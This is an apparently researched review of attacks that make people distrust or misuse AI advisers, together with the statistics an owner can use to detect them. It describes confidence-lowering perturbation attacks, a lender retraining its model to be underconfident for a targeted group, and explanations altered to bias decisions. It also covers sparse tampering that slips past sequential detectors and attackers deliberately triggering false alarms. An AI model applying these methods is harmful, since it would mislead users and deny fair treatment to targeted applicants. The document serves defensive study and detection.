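Four language models given the job of dividing the points did about as well as people. Over all 25 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than the human teams, while GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini scored slightly lower. The models replayed recorded games, so the attacker never adapted to them. Showing GPT-4o-mini the players' chat raised its score noticeably, but cutting its history from the whole game to the last three rounds made little difference. If older rounds matter so little, a model like this might trust a lying adviser again after a few honest answers, which would help an attacker who wants to regain trust but hinder one who wants the distrust to last.

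Musaffar and colleagues published the 2026 version at the International Conference on Learning Representations under a slightly different title. In its abstract, they still describe both attackers as effective, although the Beta attacker's effect in the 2025 version could have been due to chance.

### Whether distrust after an attack is a mistake

Under-reliance is defined by the outcome, so a user can under-rely on an adviser without being unreasonable. In the bird experiment, everyone who rejected the adviser in Phase 2 was wrong in hindsight, but nobody had told them that the tampering was over.

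Suppose a user thinks there is a probability *q* that the next answer is tampered with, and that tampered answers are always wrong. The adviser is otherwise right with probability *m*, and she is right with probability *h* on her own. She should follow it if

(1 − q) × m > h

If an adviser is right 96% of the time, a user who is right 60% of the time on her own should keep following it unless she expects more than 37.5% of its answers to be tampered with. An expert who is right 90% of the time should stop at about 6%. The same attack can therefore make distrust sensible for a senior radiologist but harmful for a trainee.

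A participant in the bird experiment who expected the Phase 1 attacks to continue at the same rate would have put the adviser's accuracy at about 66%. At most 67% of the pilot participants had agreed on any Phase 2 photograph, so people working alone can't have been right much more often than that, and were probably right less often. Ignoring the adviser altogether would therefore have been, at best, about as accurate for such a participant as following it. Overruling it on the few birds she felt fairly sure of would have been reasonable. The experiment found a modest drop in reliance, which is hard to call irrational.

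How long a user should distrust the adviser depends heavily on whether she learns which answers were correct. Suppose she is 90% sure that someone is still tampering with half of the answers, which would leave the adviser right 48% of the time instead of 96%. Each answer that she learns was correct doubles the odds that the tampering has stopped. If she is right 60% of the time on her own, she should go back to the adviser once she thinks there is a 25% chance that the tampering has stopped, which takes two correct answers.

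Without feedback, she can see only whether the adviser agrees with her, and she is often wrong herself. If each question has two possible answers and her mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's, a clean adviser would agree with her 59% of the time and a compromised one 50%. She would need about 60 tasks to reach the same 25%. If she tested the adviser on questions where she is right 90% of the time, she would need only three or four. So a user without feedback who is still suspicious after 20 good answers may be reasoning correctly from very weak evidence.

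These calculations treat the tampering as a fault that is either present or absent, but an attacker can also give good answers on purpose. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) analyses how people decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. A source becomes credible by being consistently accurate, and may then find it worthwhile to exploit that reputation. Good answers are weaker evidence of honesty if a dishonest source would have given them too, and the plan to attack the first and last tasks depends on users forgetting this.

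People can cope with an adviser whose motives change, at least when they know this may happen. In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues, 2014), 16 pairs of men played a game in which one bet on a lottery between two colours and the other advised him. The adviser had better information, but his pay gave him reasons to help at some stages and mislead at others. The players knew his incentives could change, and they saw the result of each bet. Of 12 models of their behaviour, the best was one in which players tracked both how honest the adviser currently was and how quickly that was changing. Players acted on their estimate of his accuracy more consistently when his intentions seemed stable.

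Users of an AI adviser seldom have this warning, and they don't seem to work it out for themselves. After the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which students had feedback, those with the always-wrong adviser rated the likelihood that its errors were accidental at an average of 5.7 on a seven-point scale, and the likelihood that someone had told it to mislead them at 5.9. Students with the always-right adviser gave 4.3 and 4.2. A bad record made people suspect both explanations more, but didn't help them tell incompetence from malice.

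Even a user who suspects malice doesn't know which kind of attacker she faces. She would see one visible error followed by a run of good answers whether the attacker wanted her to give up on the adviser or was waiting for her to come back. In the first case, if she stays away, she loses the difference between the adviser's accuracy and her own, which is 0.36 correct decisions per task in the running example. In the second, if she goes back, she loses 0.60 correct decisions on the next task attacked, since she would have had a 60% chance of getting it right alone. She should go back if attacks are rare and the tasks are of similar importance, but if a single decision matters far more than the others, she should make that one herself.

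## Tampering with explanations and confidence scores

Planting wrong answers is risky for an attacker because it lowers the adviser's accuracy, which may prompt an investigation. The attacker can avoid this by leaving correct answers in place and making them harder to believe. Many advisers show a confidence score with each recommendation, such as "sparrow, 94%", and many add an explanation. If the attacker lowers the score or corrupts the explanation, the user may reject a correct answer even though the adviser's accuracy hasn't changed.

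A falsely low confidence score can do harm immediately by leading a user to reject a correct answer, whereas a planted wrong answer does its damage later. If the user then also doubts later, unaltered advice, the tampering also works as a trust-lowering attack.

### Calibration

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the adviser is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. In symbols, for every confidence level q,

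P(answer is correct | confidence = q) = q

An adviser is underconfident if it is right more often than its scores imply, and overconfident if it is right less often.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

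ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total. Suppose an adviser gives 100 answers, 80 of them shown with 95% confidence, and an attacker has lowered the confidence shown for the other 20 to 60%. In each bin, 95% of the answers are correct. The first bin has no gap and the second has a gap of 0.35, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07. Averaging makes a large distortion of a few answers look small, so an auditor should also check the bin with the largest gap.

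### Attacks that change only the confidence

An image classifier typically turns its scores for the possible labels into probabilities, recommends the most probable label, and reports that label's probability as its confidence. An attacker can perturb the picture so that the same label still has the highest probability, but only by a small margin.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) described an early attack on confidence scores in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. The attack uses the gradient to change an image's pixels, lowering the model's confidence if its answer is correct and raising it if the answer is wrong. If a step would change the label, the attack halves the step and tries again, so the model's accuracy stays the same. One network they attacked was right on 78% of images. After changes of at most 0.5% of the pixel range, nearly all the answers in its most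 confident fifth were wrong. Such small changes are enough because they don't have to move the image across the boundary into another label.

This attack requires the attacker to know which answers are correct, or to have another accurate model to judge them by. An attacker who only wants to lower confidence scores doesn't need this knowledge, because if the adviser is usually right, most of the lowered scores will belong to correct answers.

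In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested an "underconfidence attack", which shrinks the gap between the probabilities of the recommended label and the runner-up without changing the recommendation. If the two probabilities become equal, the confidence can be no higher than 50%.

The attack needed no access to the model's internals. On everyday images, it cut one network's average confidence from 92% to 47%, with an average of 74 queries per image, while accuracy stayed at 88%. On German traffic signs, it cut confidence from 98% to 59%, while accuracy stayed at 97%. Lowering confidence was easier than raising it. For everyday images that started at about 90%, removing ten points took about nine queries, and adding nearly as much took 37. Standard detectors of adversarial inputs did worse on these attacks than on ordinary ones. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is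 perfect, one detector's score fell from 100 to 70.5.

The adviser's owner may also have a reason to lower its confidence. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, imagine a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender retrains its model so that it still predicts correctly whether these people will repay, but with so little confidence that their applications go to a burdensome review. For the targeted group, training pushes the model towards these probabilities:

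- True outcome: ε + (1 − ε) ÷ C
- Each other outcome: (1 − ε) ÷ C

C is the number of possible outcomes, and ε is the small lead that keeps the true outcome the most likely. With two outcomes and an ε of 0.2, the true outcome gets 60% and the other gets 40%. In a test on loan data, the researchers targeted applicants under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan. The model's predictions were still correct for 94% of them.

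The lender in this example wants to deter applicants, not to make its own staff distrust the model, but someone who wanted to cause that distrust could use the same method.

Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor catch the lender by running the model on reference data and flagging it if the gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin exceeds a set limit. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor verify the result without seeing the model. In the loan test, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, but the gap in the targeted bin was 0.11. The audit can miss the tampering if the reference data include too few people from the targeted group. Failing the audit doesn't prove intent, because models can be badly calibrated by accident.

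The audit also examines only the model, so it would miss an outsider who perturbs pictures as they arrive or rewrites the scores on the screen. An organisation that learns the correct answers could catch this by comparing them with the scores its users saw. If scores of 60% are accurate, ten answers in a row with that score will all be correct only about 0.6% of the time.

All three teams tested their attacks on models and did not measure how people responded.

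### How people respond to low confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how falsely low confidence scores affect people, although without an attacker. Their 126 online participants had to identify photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw the adviser's answer and its confidence, then gave a final answer. People working alone got about 65% right. The adviser followed a script and was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs, participants rated their trust and judged whether the scores were too low, accurate or too high. They then identified 30 more photographs. Nobody received feedback.

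In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people beforehand whether the adviser's scores were too low, accurate or too high. These participants also got feedback during practice.

| Average confidence shown (adviser always 70% accurate) | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning: noticed that the scores were wrong | 29% | – | 26% |
| No warning: switched to the adviser's answer | 40% | 57% | 70% |
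| No warning: gain in accuracy from the advice (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| Warning and feedback: noticed that the scores were wrong | 76% | – | 74% |
| Warning and feedback: switched to the adviser's answer | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Warning and feedback: gain in accuracy (points) | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

Without a warning, people who saw falsely low scores gained only about half as much from the advice as people who saw accurate ones. When the adviser was right, people switched to its answer on 17% of tasks if they saw falsely low scores and 27% if they saw accurate ones. (Both figures are low, apparently because they include tasks on which people had already chosen the right city.) The overall difference in switching was about 0.7 standard deviations. This is more than twice the gap in reliance in the bird experiment, but the two are hard to compare because that experiment had no untampered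 group.

Few people noticed that the scores were too low, and the groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the problem. Participants seem to have taken the scores at face value, which was reasonable given what they knew. Someone who is right 65% of the time should generally follow an adviser that is right 70% of the time but ignore one that is right 60% of the time, and the ten-point change moved the adviser's apparent accuracy from above 65% to below it.

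With a better adviser, an attacker would have to lower the scores further. If the adviser is right 96% of the time and the user 60%, a user who believes the score should prefer her own answer only when the score falls below 60%. An underconfidence attack that closes the gap between the top two labels always lowers the score below that threshold.

A falsely low score makes people reject the answer only if they believe the score. Yet exposing the false scores did not solve the problem in the second experiment. Most people recognised that the scores were too low, but they used the advice about as little as people who had received no warning. They also trusted the adviser's answers less, at 4.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.0. Among people who saw falsely high scores, those who got the warning and feedback took less of the correct advice than those who did not. Li and colleagues suggest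 that distrust of the scores spread to the answers. The warned and unwarned groups were in separate experiments, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than comparisons within each experiment. Still, an attacker who wants people to ignore the adviser might benefit even if the false scores are discovered.

The scores in the city experiment were false throughout, so the experiment can't show whether people would have kept rejecting advice once the scores became accurate. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 questions about invented facts, each with an AI system's answer and confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the truth. For one group of 40 people, the first ten questions had reasonable scores,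 the next five had correct answers with only 10–40% confidence, and the last 45 had reasonable scores again.

Those five answers had a lasting effect. The group bet less on average than a control group of 39 people (p < 0.001), and after the false scores it earned about 4.2 cents per question, compared with 5.2 for the control group. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a trust-lowering attack through confidence scores, because every answer with a false score was correct and the damage continued after the tampering stopped. But participants could also bet that the AI was wrong, so a smaller bet shows that they were less sure when to believe it, rather than that they rejected correct advice. They also could not work out the answers themselves.

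Five confident wrong answers did slightly more damage, cutting earnings to 4.0 cents per question. After the 40th question, the people who had seen them still bet an average of only 5.3 cents, against 6.8 in the control group, despite getting feedback every time. A single confident error caused no clear drop. The distrust also spread between topics. When Dhuliawala and colleagues put the confident errors only among the maths questions or only among the trivia, people bet less on both.

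An attacker might do better to raise the confidence scores on the adviser's mistakes than to lower them on its correct answers. This adds no errors to the record, but the attacker has few chances to do it, because an adviser that is right 96% of the time makes only about one mistake in 25 answers.

### Altered explanations

An explanation has no single number that an attacker can lower, so Li and Yin used data to learn how people respond to explanations. In their experiment, an explanation was a set of scores showing how strongly each fact about a case, or each word in a text, had pushed the AI towards its recommendation.

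The researchers first collected decisions from 272 people, who each did 15 tasks with an AI system's recommendations and explanations. They trained a small neural network to predict these decisions, and it got 65–79% of them right, depending on the task. They then used the network's gradients to adjust the explanation scores until it predicted the decision they wanted. The adjusted scores had to add up to a total that still supported the AI's recommendation, so that the explanation would not openly contradict it. The researchers left the recommendation unchanged and needed no access to the AI model.

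Li and Yin tested explanations that had been altered to make people's decisions unfair to certain groups. They compared 310 new participants who saw these explanations with about 600 who saw explanations from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP.

| Task | AI accuracy | Saw altered explanations | Bias the researchers aimed for | Less fair decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | 76% | 82 | Yes for men, no for women | Yes (p < 0.05) |
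| Will this defendant reoffend? | 62% | 92 | Yes for Black defendants, no for white ones | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Is this text biased? | 79% | 71 | Yes if it leans Democratic, no if Republican | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Is this text toxic? | 86% | 65 | Yes if the target is white, no if Black | Marginal (p < 0.1) |

Li and Yin measured unfairness as the difference between groups in false positives and, separately, in false negatives. Each effect in the table appeared in only one of these measures, so the manipulation worked, but less consistently than it seems from the table alone.

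They concluded that people generally didn't notice anything odd. They inferred this from ratings of how transparent, useful and trustworthy the explanations seemed, so there is no figure for how many people became suspicious. The ratings were mostly the same for altered and ordinary explanations, except in the toxicity task, where people trusted the AI less with altered explanations than with LIME's (p < 0.01). This hints that tampering with explanations can lower trust, but it is one result among two dozen sets of ratings and could be due to chance.

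Li and Yin also used the same method to help people. They chose explanations to steer 276 other participants towards the decision most likely to be right, and accuracy improved in three of the four tasks. An attacker could instead choose explanations that steer people away from the adviser's correct answers. The unfairness experiment probably included some cases like this, such as when the AI correctly predicted that a woman earned over $50,000 and the altered explanation was meant to make people disagree. But Li and Yin did not report how often those participants rejected correct advice, or test whether they later distrusted advice that came with unaltered explanations.

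*When AI Persuades*, by Fan and colleagues, studied an attack with the opposite aim, which uses explanations to preserve trust in wrong answers. Its 205 participants each saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answers and explanations. Ten answers were correct with sound explanations, and 30 were wrong with persuasive ones. In the roughly 65% of ratings that participants said they had based on the explanation, they trusted correct and wrong answers about equally (4.59 and 4.53 on a seven-point scale). But when they relied on their own knowledge, they rated correct answers 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47. They also distrusted wrong answers to easy questions, but trusted wrong answers to hard questions slightly more than correct ones.

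Fan and colleagues also report that trust rose from 4.2 to above 5.8 after ten good explanations in a row. They appear to have defined these runs by participants' own ratings, as with the runs of detected attacks. Each participant saw only ten honest explanations, scattered at random among the misleading ones, so the runs are very unlikely to have consisted of honest explanations. The result is therefore weak evidence that good explanations restore trust.

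The explanations that failed to persuade are more useful to an attacker who wants people to reject correct advice. The most persuasive explanations generally had a neutral tone and cited sources or statistics. Trust dropped sharply when the style didn't fit, as when a formal proof came with flattery. Someone who controls an adviser's explanations could attach ill-fitting ones to correct answers to make people distrust them. Fan and colleagues did not test this, because every correct answer in their experiment came with a sound explanation. The idea is plausible, since Dhuliawala and colleagues cite earlier studies in which inaccurate explanations reduced trust. But there is better evidence that false confidence scores make people reject correct advice than that bad explanations do.

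## Telling an attack from ordinary error

Suppose an adviser that normally recognises birds starts calling sparrows gulls. Its owner might want to make any of three claims:

1. The adviser is wrong more often than usual. A count of its errors can show this if the owner knows its normal error rate.
2. Its errors fall in an unusual pattern, such as mostly on easy photographs. To show this, the owner has to know where its ordinary errors fall.
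3. Someone caused the errors. This takes evidence about the cause, because a software update or a dirty lens can also produce a burst of errors in odd places.

Tampering that only lowers confidence scores or spoils explanations leaves no wrong answers to count, so the tests below would miss it.

### What users can tell

Users are the first to see an adviser's strange answers, but they are poor judges of the cause. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students suspected honest error about as much as deceit, even after feedback had exposed four false answers in a row. Those whose adviser was right half the time also rated the two explanations equally, at 4.9 out of 7. The students may all have been more suspicious than ordinary users, because the consent form disclosed that the study involved some deception.

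The students had little evidence for telling an attack from ordinary error. An honest adviser that guessed would get four two-option questions in a row wrong one time in 16. An honest adviser that shared common misconceptions would do so more often, because the researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong.

The results were less consistent for students who got no feedback. In Experiment 2, they rated honest error as less likely for the adviser that was always wrong (4.1) than for the one that was right half the time (4.9, p = 0.033), but their ratings of deceit did not differ significantly. In Experiment 3, students who talked to the adviser without getting feedback did rate deceit differently depending on the adviser's record (p < 0.001).

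Professionals also have trouble telling attacks from errors, though the evidence comes from navigation and vehicles rather than AI advisers. Raymaker, Pickren and colleagues (2025), in *A Sea of Cyber Threats*, interviewed 21 ship's officers, ten of whom had experienced interference with their navigation equipment. Two officers described interference that they thought was an attack but could not confirm. Another, whose ship received false tracking signals near Taiwan, said the crew had come to treat the tracking system as a source of truth and had to work to convince themselves that the display was wrong. One officer complained that the security training hardly explained how to identify an attack. Fourteen said their ships had no plan for responding to one.

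Going through an attack seemed to make the officers less confident. Eight of the 10 who had been through one were not confident they could handle another, and only two of the 11 who felt confident or unconcerned had faced one.

Air traffic controllers did badly even when they knew attacks were coming. Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, gave eight experienced Swedish controllers simulated traffic with six kinds of attack, such as aircraft that ignored instructions or reported false altitudes. A controller earned up to 100 points for identifying an attack and lost 100 for missing or misnaming it, and the researchers then weighted the points by difficulty. No controller scored above zero in either measured run. The average rose from −391 to −199 after a training video, but the study had no comparison group, so practice alone may explain the gain. One controller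 said it is hard to stay vigilant for something that almost never happens. Another said the equipment at work, which the simulator lacked, lets controllers tell a pilot's error from an attack.

Warning people of a possible attack helps only if the warning is right. In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) had pilots fly a simulated approach to Munich twice, once with and once without a radio message saying that the aircraft might be under cyberattack. For about half of the pilots, the researchers falsified a radio beacon, so that a cockpit needle swung round as if the aircraft had already passed the beacon.

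| Pilots who turned at the right place | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Under attack (10 pilots) | 7 | 4 |
| Not under attack (11 pilots) | 8 | 11 |

Three more pilots got the turn right with a true warning, and three fewer with a false one. Either difference could easily be due to chance in a group this small. The false warning also raised the pilots' workload from 24 to 37 on a 100-point scale.

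Without a warning, pilots under attack rated their trust in the aircraft's systems at 3.95 out of 7, compared with 5.49 for pilots who were not under attack. Gontar and colleagues found no clear sign that a true warning restored this trust, although one might expect it to, since pilots could then attribute the problem to an attacker rather than to their instruments.

Knowing that a failure was an attack may reduce trust further. In *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays*, 38 people rode in a simulated automated car and experienced both a silent display failure and an open ransomware attack. Their trust fell more after the ransomware. The two events also differed in how obvious they were, so knowing there was an attacker may not be the reason.

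Suspecting an attack may itself harm performance. *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* describes an experiment in which 32 air-force officers supervised an unmanned ground vehicle under possible cyberattack. Greater suspicion was associated with worse joint performance by officer and vehicle. Suspicion may have distracted the officers, or they may have grown suspicious because the mission was going badly.

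### How unusual a burst of errors is

An organisation that learns the correct answers can tell an attack from ordinary error better by testing the adviser's error record than by relying on users' impressions. The illustrative calculations below use figures from the bird experiment in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*. In that experiment, the model normally got 4% of photographs wrong. The attacker tampered with five of 16 photographs, and eight of the 16 were easy.

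Suppose that the adviser gets five of the eight easy photographs wrong. If nobody has tampered with it and each answer has an independent 4% chance of being wrong, the probability of five or more errors is

Σ C(8, k) × 0.04ᵏ × 0.96⁸⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 8

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the eight answers are wrong. The sum is about 5 in a million. Without looking at which photographs were easy, five or more errors in all 16 would have a probability of about 3 in 10,000. Either figure rules out bad luck for practical purposes, if the assumptions hold.

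The 4% error rate may be too low, because it comes from a test on little more than 100 photographs, and a true rate of 9% would also fit that result. At 9%, the probability of five errors in eight rises about fiftyfold, to 1 in 4,000.

Errors also tend to come in clusters, which matters more. If one session in 100 uses a faulty camera, and the adviser gets 60% of that camera's photographs wrong, about six sessions in 1,000 will have five or more errors in eight without any attacker. That is over a thousand times as many as the first calculation predicts. The probability of 5 in a million is therefore evidence against independent errors at a steady 4% rate, but not against a faulty camera.

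### Where the errors fall

An attacker who prefers easy tasks may leave a pattern as well as a count. If five errors fall at random among 16 tasks, the probability that all five land on the eight easy ones is

C(8, 5) ÷ C(16, 5) = 56 ÷ 4,368

or about 1.3%. This test needs no normal error rate, because it takes the five errors as given and looks only at where they fell.

If just one of the five errors falls on a hard task, though, the test provides almost no evidence of an attack, because at least four of five errors would fall on the easy half 14% of the time by chance. An attacker would often choose at least one hard task by mistake. The predictor in the bird experiment sorted 87% of photographs correctly, and if each of the attacker's five choices has an 87% chance of being easy, all five will be easy only about half the time. Pooling many sessions would give the owner stronger evidence,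 provided that the attacker has tampered with many of them.

The owner must also choose which pattern to test for before looking at the data. Someone who checks whether the errors cluster on easy tasks, on one species, on Mondays and on one user's screen will eventually find a cluster that arose by chance.

Then there is the question of what counts as normal. Random scatter would be a strange pattern for a person, who makes most mistakes on hard tasks. AI systems can fail on tasks that people find easy while doing well on hard ones, an unevenness that researchers call the jagged frontier. Anthis and colleagues give the examples of systems that stumble over counting the letters in a common word or over a reworded riddle, yet speak dozens of languages. How suspicious five easy errors are depends heavily on which kind of adviser made them:

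| Where the adviser's ordinary errors tend to fall | Chance that all five land on the easy tasks |
|---|---|
| Odds of an error three times as high on hard tasks | 0.05% |
| Equal odds on easy and hard tasks | 1.3% |
| Odds of an error three times as high on easy tasks | 12% |

To tell which row applies, the owner needs records made before any attack. These may not exist for a new adviser or one that the vendor has just updated.

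### Testing as the answers come in

The tests so far look back over a finished session. A sequential test updates a score after each answer and raises an alarm as soon as the score is high enough. It compares two hypotheses, here that the adviser is wrong 4% of the time, as usual, or 30% of the time, as it might be under attack. Each answer changes the score by the logarithm of how much likelier that answer is under the second hypothesis:

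- An error adds ln(0.30 ÷ 0.04) = 2.015.
- A correct answer adds ln(0.70 ÷ 0.96) = −0.316.

A common threshold is 4.6, roughly the logarithm of 100, so an alarm means the record is about 100 times more likely at a 30% error rate than at a 4% one. Three errors and four correct answers give 3 × 2.015 − 4 × 0.316 = 4.78, which is enough to raise the alarm. With a fifth correct answer, the score would be 4.47 and the test would continue. Five errors in 16 answers always raise the alarm, by the fifth error at the latest.

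At this threshold, an adviser whose true error rate is 4% has at most about a 1% chance of ever setting off the alarm, however long the test runs. But the score falls while the adviser does well. After 100 answers with four errors, it is about −22, and if an attack then raised the error rate to 30%, the score would take about 70 more answers on average to reach the threshold. Engineers shorten this delay by never letting the score drop below zero, a method called a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. The alarm then goes off after only about 12 answers of the attack. The 1% guarantee no longer holds, though, because a chart that keeps resetting to zero will eventually raise a false alarm.

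A patient attacker can avoid triggering either version. Tampering with one answer in 100 raises the error rate from 4% to just under 5%. Even a test designed to detect that change would need about 4,000 answers on average, and by then the attacker would have planted some 40 errors. Nobody has shown that such sparse errors would reduce people's reliance on the adviser, so the attack may have no effect even if it goes undetected. The burst of errors in the bird experiment did affect people, but it would have been easy to detect for anyone who had the correct answers.

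### When nobody knows the correct answers

The organisation often learns the correct answers late or never. A lender finds out within a few years whether the borrowers it accepted have repaid, but not whether those it rejected would have. In such cases, the organisation has to look for indirect signs that the adviser has changed.

One option is to compare the adviser's current inputs or recommendations with those from an earlier period. If the adviser used to answer "gull" for 11% of photographs and now does so for 25%, the cause may be an attack, or more of the photographs may show gulls. An attacker who spreads the wrong labels evenly over the nine species would barely change each species' share of the answers.

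Another option is to estimate accuracy from the adviser's confidence scores. If the scores are calibrated, a falling average suggests that accuracy is falling too. But an attacker can make the adviser assign high confidence to wrong answers, as Galil and El-Yaniv did.

Users' first answers, given before they see the advice, are perhaps the most useful substitute for the truth. Suppose that people working alone are right about 95% of easy photographs, and the adviser about 96%. Users and adviser should then disagree on about 9% of easy photographs. If an attacker corrupts the advice on five of the eight easy photographs in a session, they will disagree on most of the eight. Five or more disagreements would happen by chance in about one session in 4,000. This is strong evidence of an attack, though much weaker than when the defender knows which advice was wrong, where the chance is 5 in a million.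 The method works only where people are reliably right without help, but that may be enough. An attack on easy tasks probably works by showing users errors they can recognise, and a defender who records their first answers can detect the same errors.

None of these checks separates an attack from data drift, a change over time in the cases that a deployed model receives. A new camera, a different season or a new group of patients can cause it. Drift can raise the error rate and put the errors in the same place as an attack does. It can also make the model fail on tasks that people find easy. For example, a model trained on summer photographs may not recognise a sparrow in the snow.

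An owner could look for two differences between drift and an attack. Drift should affect every user who submits the same kind of photograph, whereas an intruder might target one person. Drift also shouldn't depend on what the user just did. An attacker who plans ahead tampers more when a user seems trusting and less when she has already stopped listening, so errors that vary with her acceptances and rejections, after allowing for the difficulty of the tasks, would be hard to attribute to drift. Nobody appears to have tried this test. It would fail against an attacker who ignores the user's reactions, like the one in the bird experiment.

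### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that an attacker strikes in one session out of 1,000, and that the detector catches 90% of attacks but also raises an alarm in 1% of ordinary sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions:

| | Sessions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 90 |
| Not attacked | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. One attack in 1,000 sessions is a generous assumption for a kind of attack with no documented cases. If the rate were one in a million, only about one alarm in 11,000 would be real.

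The sequential test has the same problem. Evidence that is 100 times more likely under attack raises a prior chance of one in 1,000 to only about one in 11. The full record of five errors in 16 answers is about 735 times more likely at a 30% error rate than at 4%, but it raises the chance of an attack to only 42%.

Requiring a second detector to agree before anyone acts can reduce false alarms. It helps most if the second detector examines something different from the first, such as who has logged in to the system. If the second detector had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, 81 real alarms and ten false ones would remain, so 89% of alarms would be real. But their mistakes are probably related. For example, a faulty camera would set off both a test of the error rate and a test of disagreement with users.

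The 42% assumes that the only alternative to an attack is bad luck, but a fault could also cause the errors. If faults that cause a similar burst of errors occur in one session out of 100, ten times as often as attacks, then a fault is ten times as likely as an attack to have caused a given burst. However, all five errors fell on easy tasks, which happens in about half of attacks but in only 1.3% of faults if faults scatter errors at random. This pattern is about 39 times as likely under an attack, so an attack becomes about four times as likely as a fault. If the fault is instead a kind of drift that makes errors on easy tasks more likely, and puts all five errors there 12% of the time, a fault remains more than twice as likely as an attack.

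The same error record can point to an attack or to a fault, depending on how the adviser fails when nobody interferes. An owner who has never studied those ordinary failures can't tell which it is by getting a smaller p-value.

### Finding evidence of a cause

Industrial engineers face the same problem when a pump or a valve starts to behave oddly. According to *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), researchers trying to build anomaly detectors for plants had concluded in several cases that most techniques could not tell a fault from an attack. Plant operators consulted for the paper said they would respond differently to the two, and one pointed out that there is no need to shut down a whole system for what may be a fault. The paper also warns that reporting a fault as an attack can cause panic.

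Evidence from outside the misbehaving component seems to help distinguish an attack from an ordinary error. *CyPhERS* (2023) used data from a set of water tanks under attack to compare three existing detectors with a system that monitors both physical readings and network traffic. The existing detectors flagged anomalies, but none could indicate that a cyberattack had caused them. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026) describes a method for small energy systems. The method traces untrusted data through the control software and matches the trail against physical measurements, but human analysts still have to pick out the relevant trails and interpret the matches.

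Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, used a mathematical model of the physical system to separate faults from attacks in simulations. This method would be hard to apply to an AI adviser. Engineers can use physics to predict how a healthy machine should respond to a command, but they have no comparable equations to predict which sparrows a classifier would misidentify through ordinary error.

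For an adviser, the equivalent of the network traffic would be access logs, the history of software changes, and a comparison of the model's output with what the user saw on screen. The owner can use an error record to decide when to search these. If the logs show that an unknown account rewrote five recommendations, the owner has little need for statistical evidence of an attack.

Attacks also become easier to tell from faults over time. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) simulated oilfield sensors that went wrong through wear, weather or tampering. Its system detected every attack, with a median delay of 1.7 hours, compared with 7.3 hours for faults. When the alarm went off, the system identified the right cause for only 42% of attacks, because the early signs resembled a fault. Six hours later, it identified the right cause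 for 73% of them. For faults, the figure rose only from 74% to 79%.

In the simulation, responding to each alarm according to its most likely cause led to about twice as much loss as passing every alarm to a person (8.80 against 4.28 on the study's scale), because it dismissed 58% of attacks as harmless. This result depends on the losses that the researchers assumed, and an organisation swamped with false alarms might find it too burdensome to investigate every one.

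With an attack on trust, it also matters who receives the alarm. A message telling users that someone may have corrupted their adviser gives them a good reason to ignore the adviser, which is what the attacker wants. A false alarm does the same damage without an attacker. An attacker who learns how the detector works could also trigger it deliberately with a few clumsy errors, so that the warning makes users distrust the adviser. This is a reason to send uncertain alarms to the people who can search the logs, and to tell users only once there is something definite to report. The exception is when the next decision could do serious harm, since a user who hasn't been warned may follow a tampered answer during the search.

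## Checking inputs, comparing models and setting decoys

An owner who suspects an attack can look for the tampering itself instead of inferring it from the adviser's errors. Unlike tests on error patterns, this can work on a single recommendation, before anyone knows the correct answer. But each method covers only part of the path from the camera to the user's screen, and an attacker can tamper with another part.

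### Comparing the input with the original

The simplest check is whether the model received the same picture that the camera took. The camera computes a hash of each picture, a short string that acts as the file's fingerprint, and signs the hash with a secret key. The adviser's computer calculates the hash again when the picture arrives. If anyone has changed even one pixel on the way, the two hashes differ. The signature stops an intruder from replacing both the picture and its hash.

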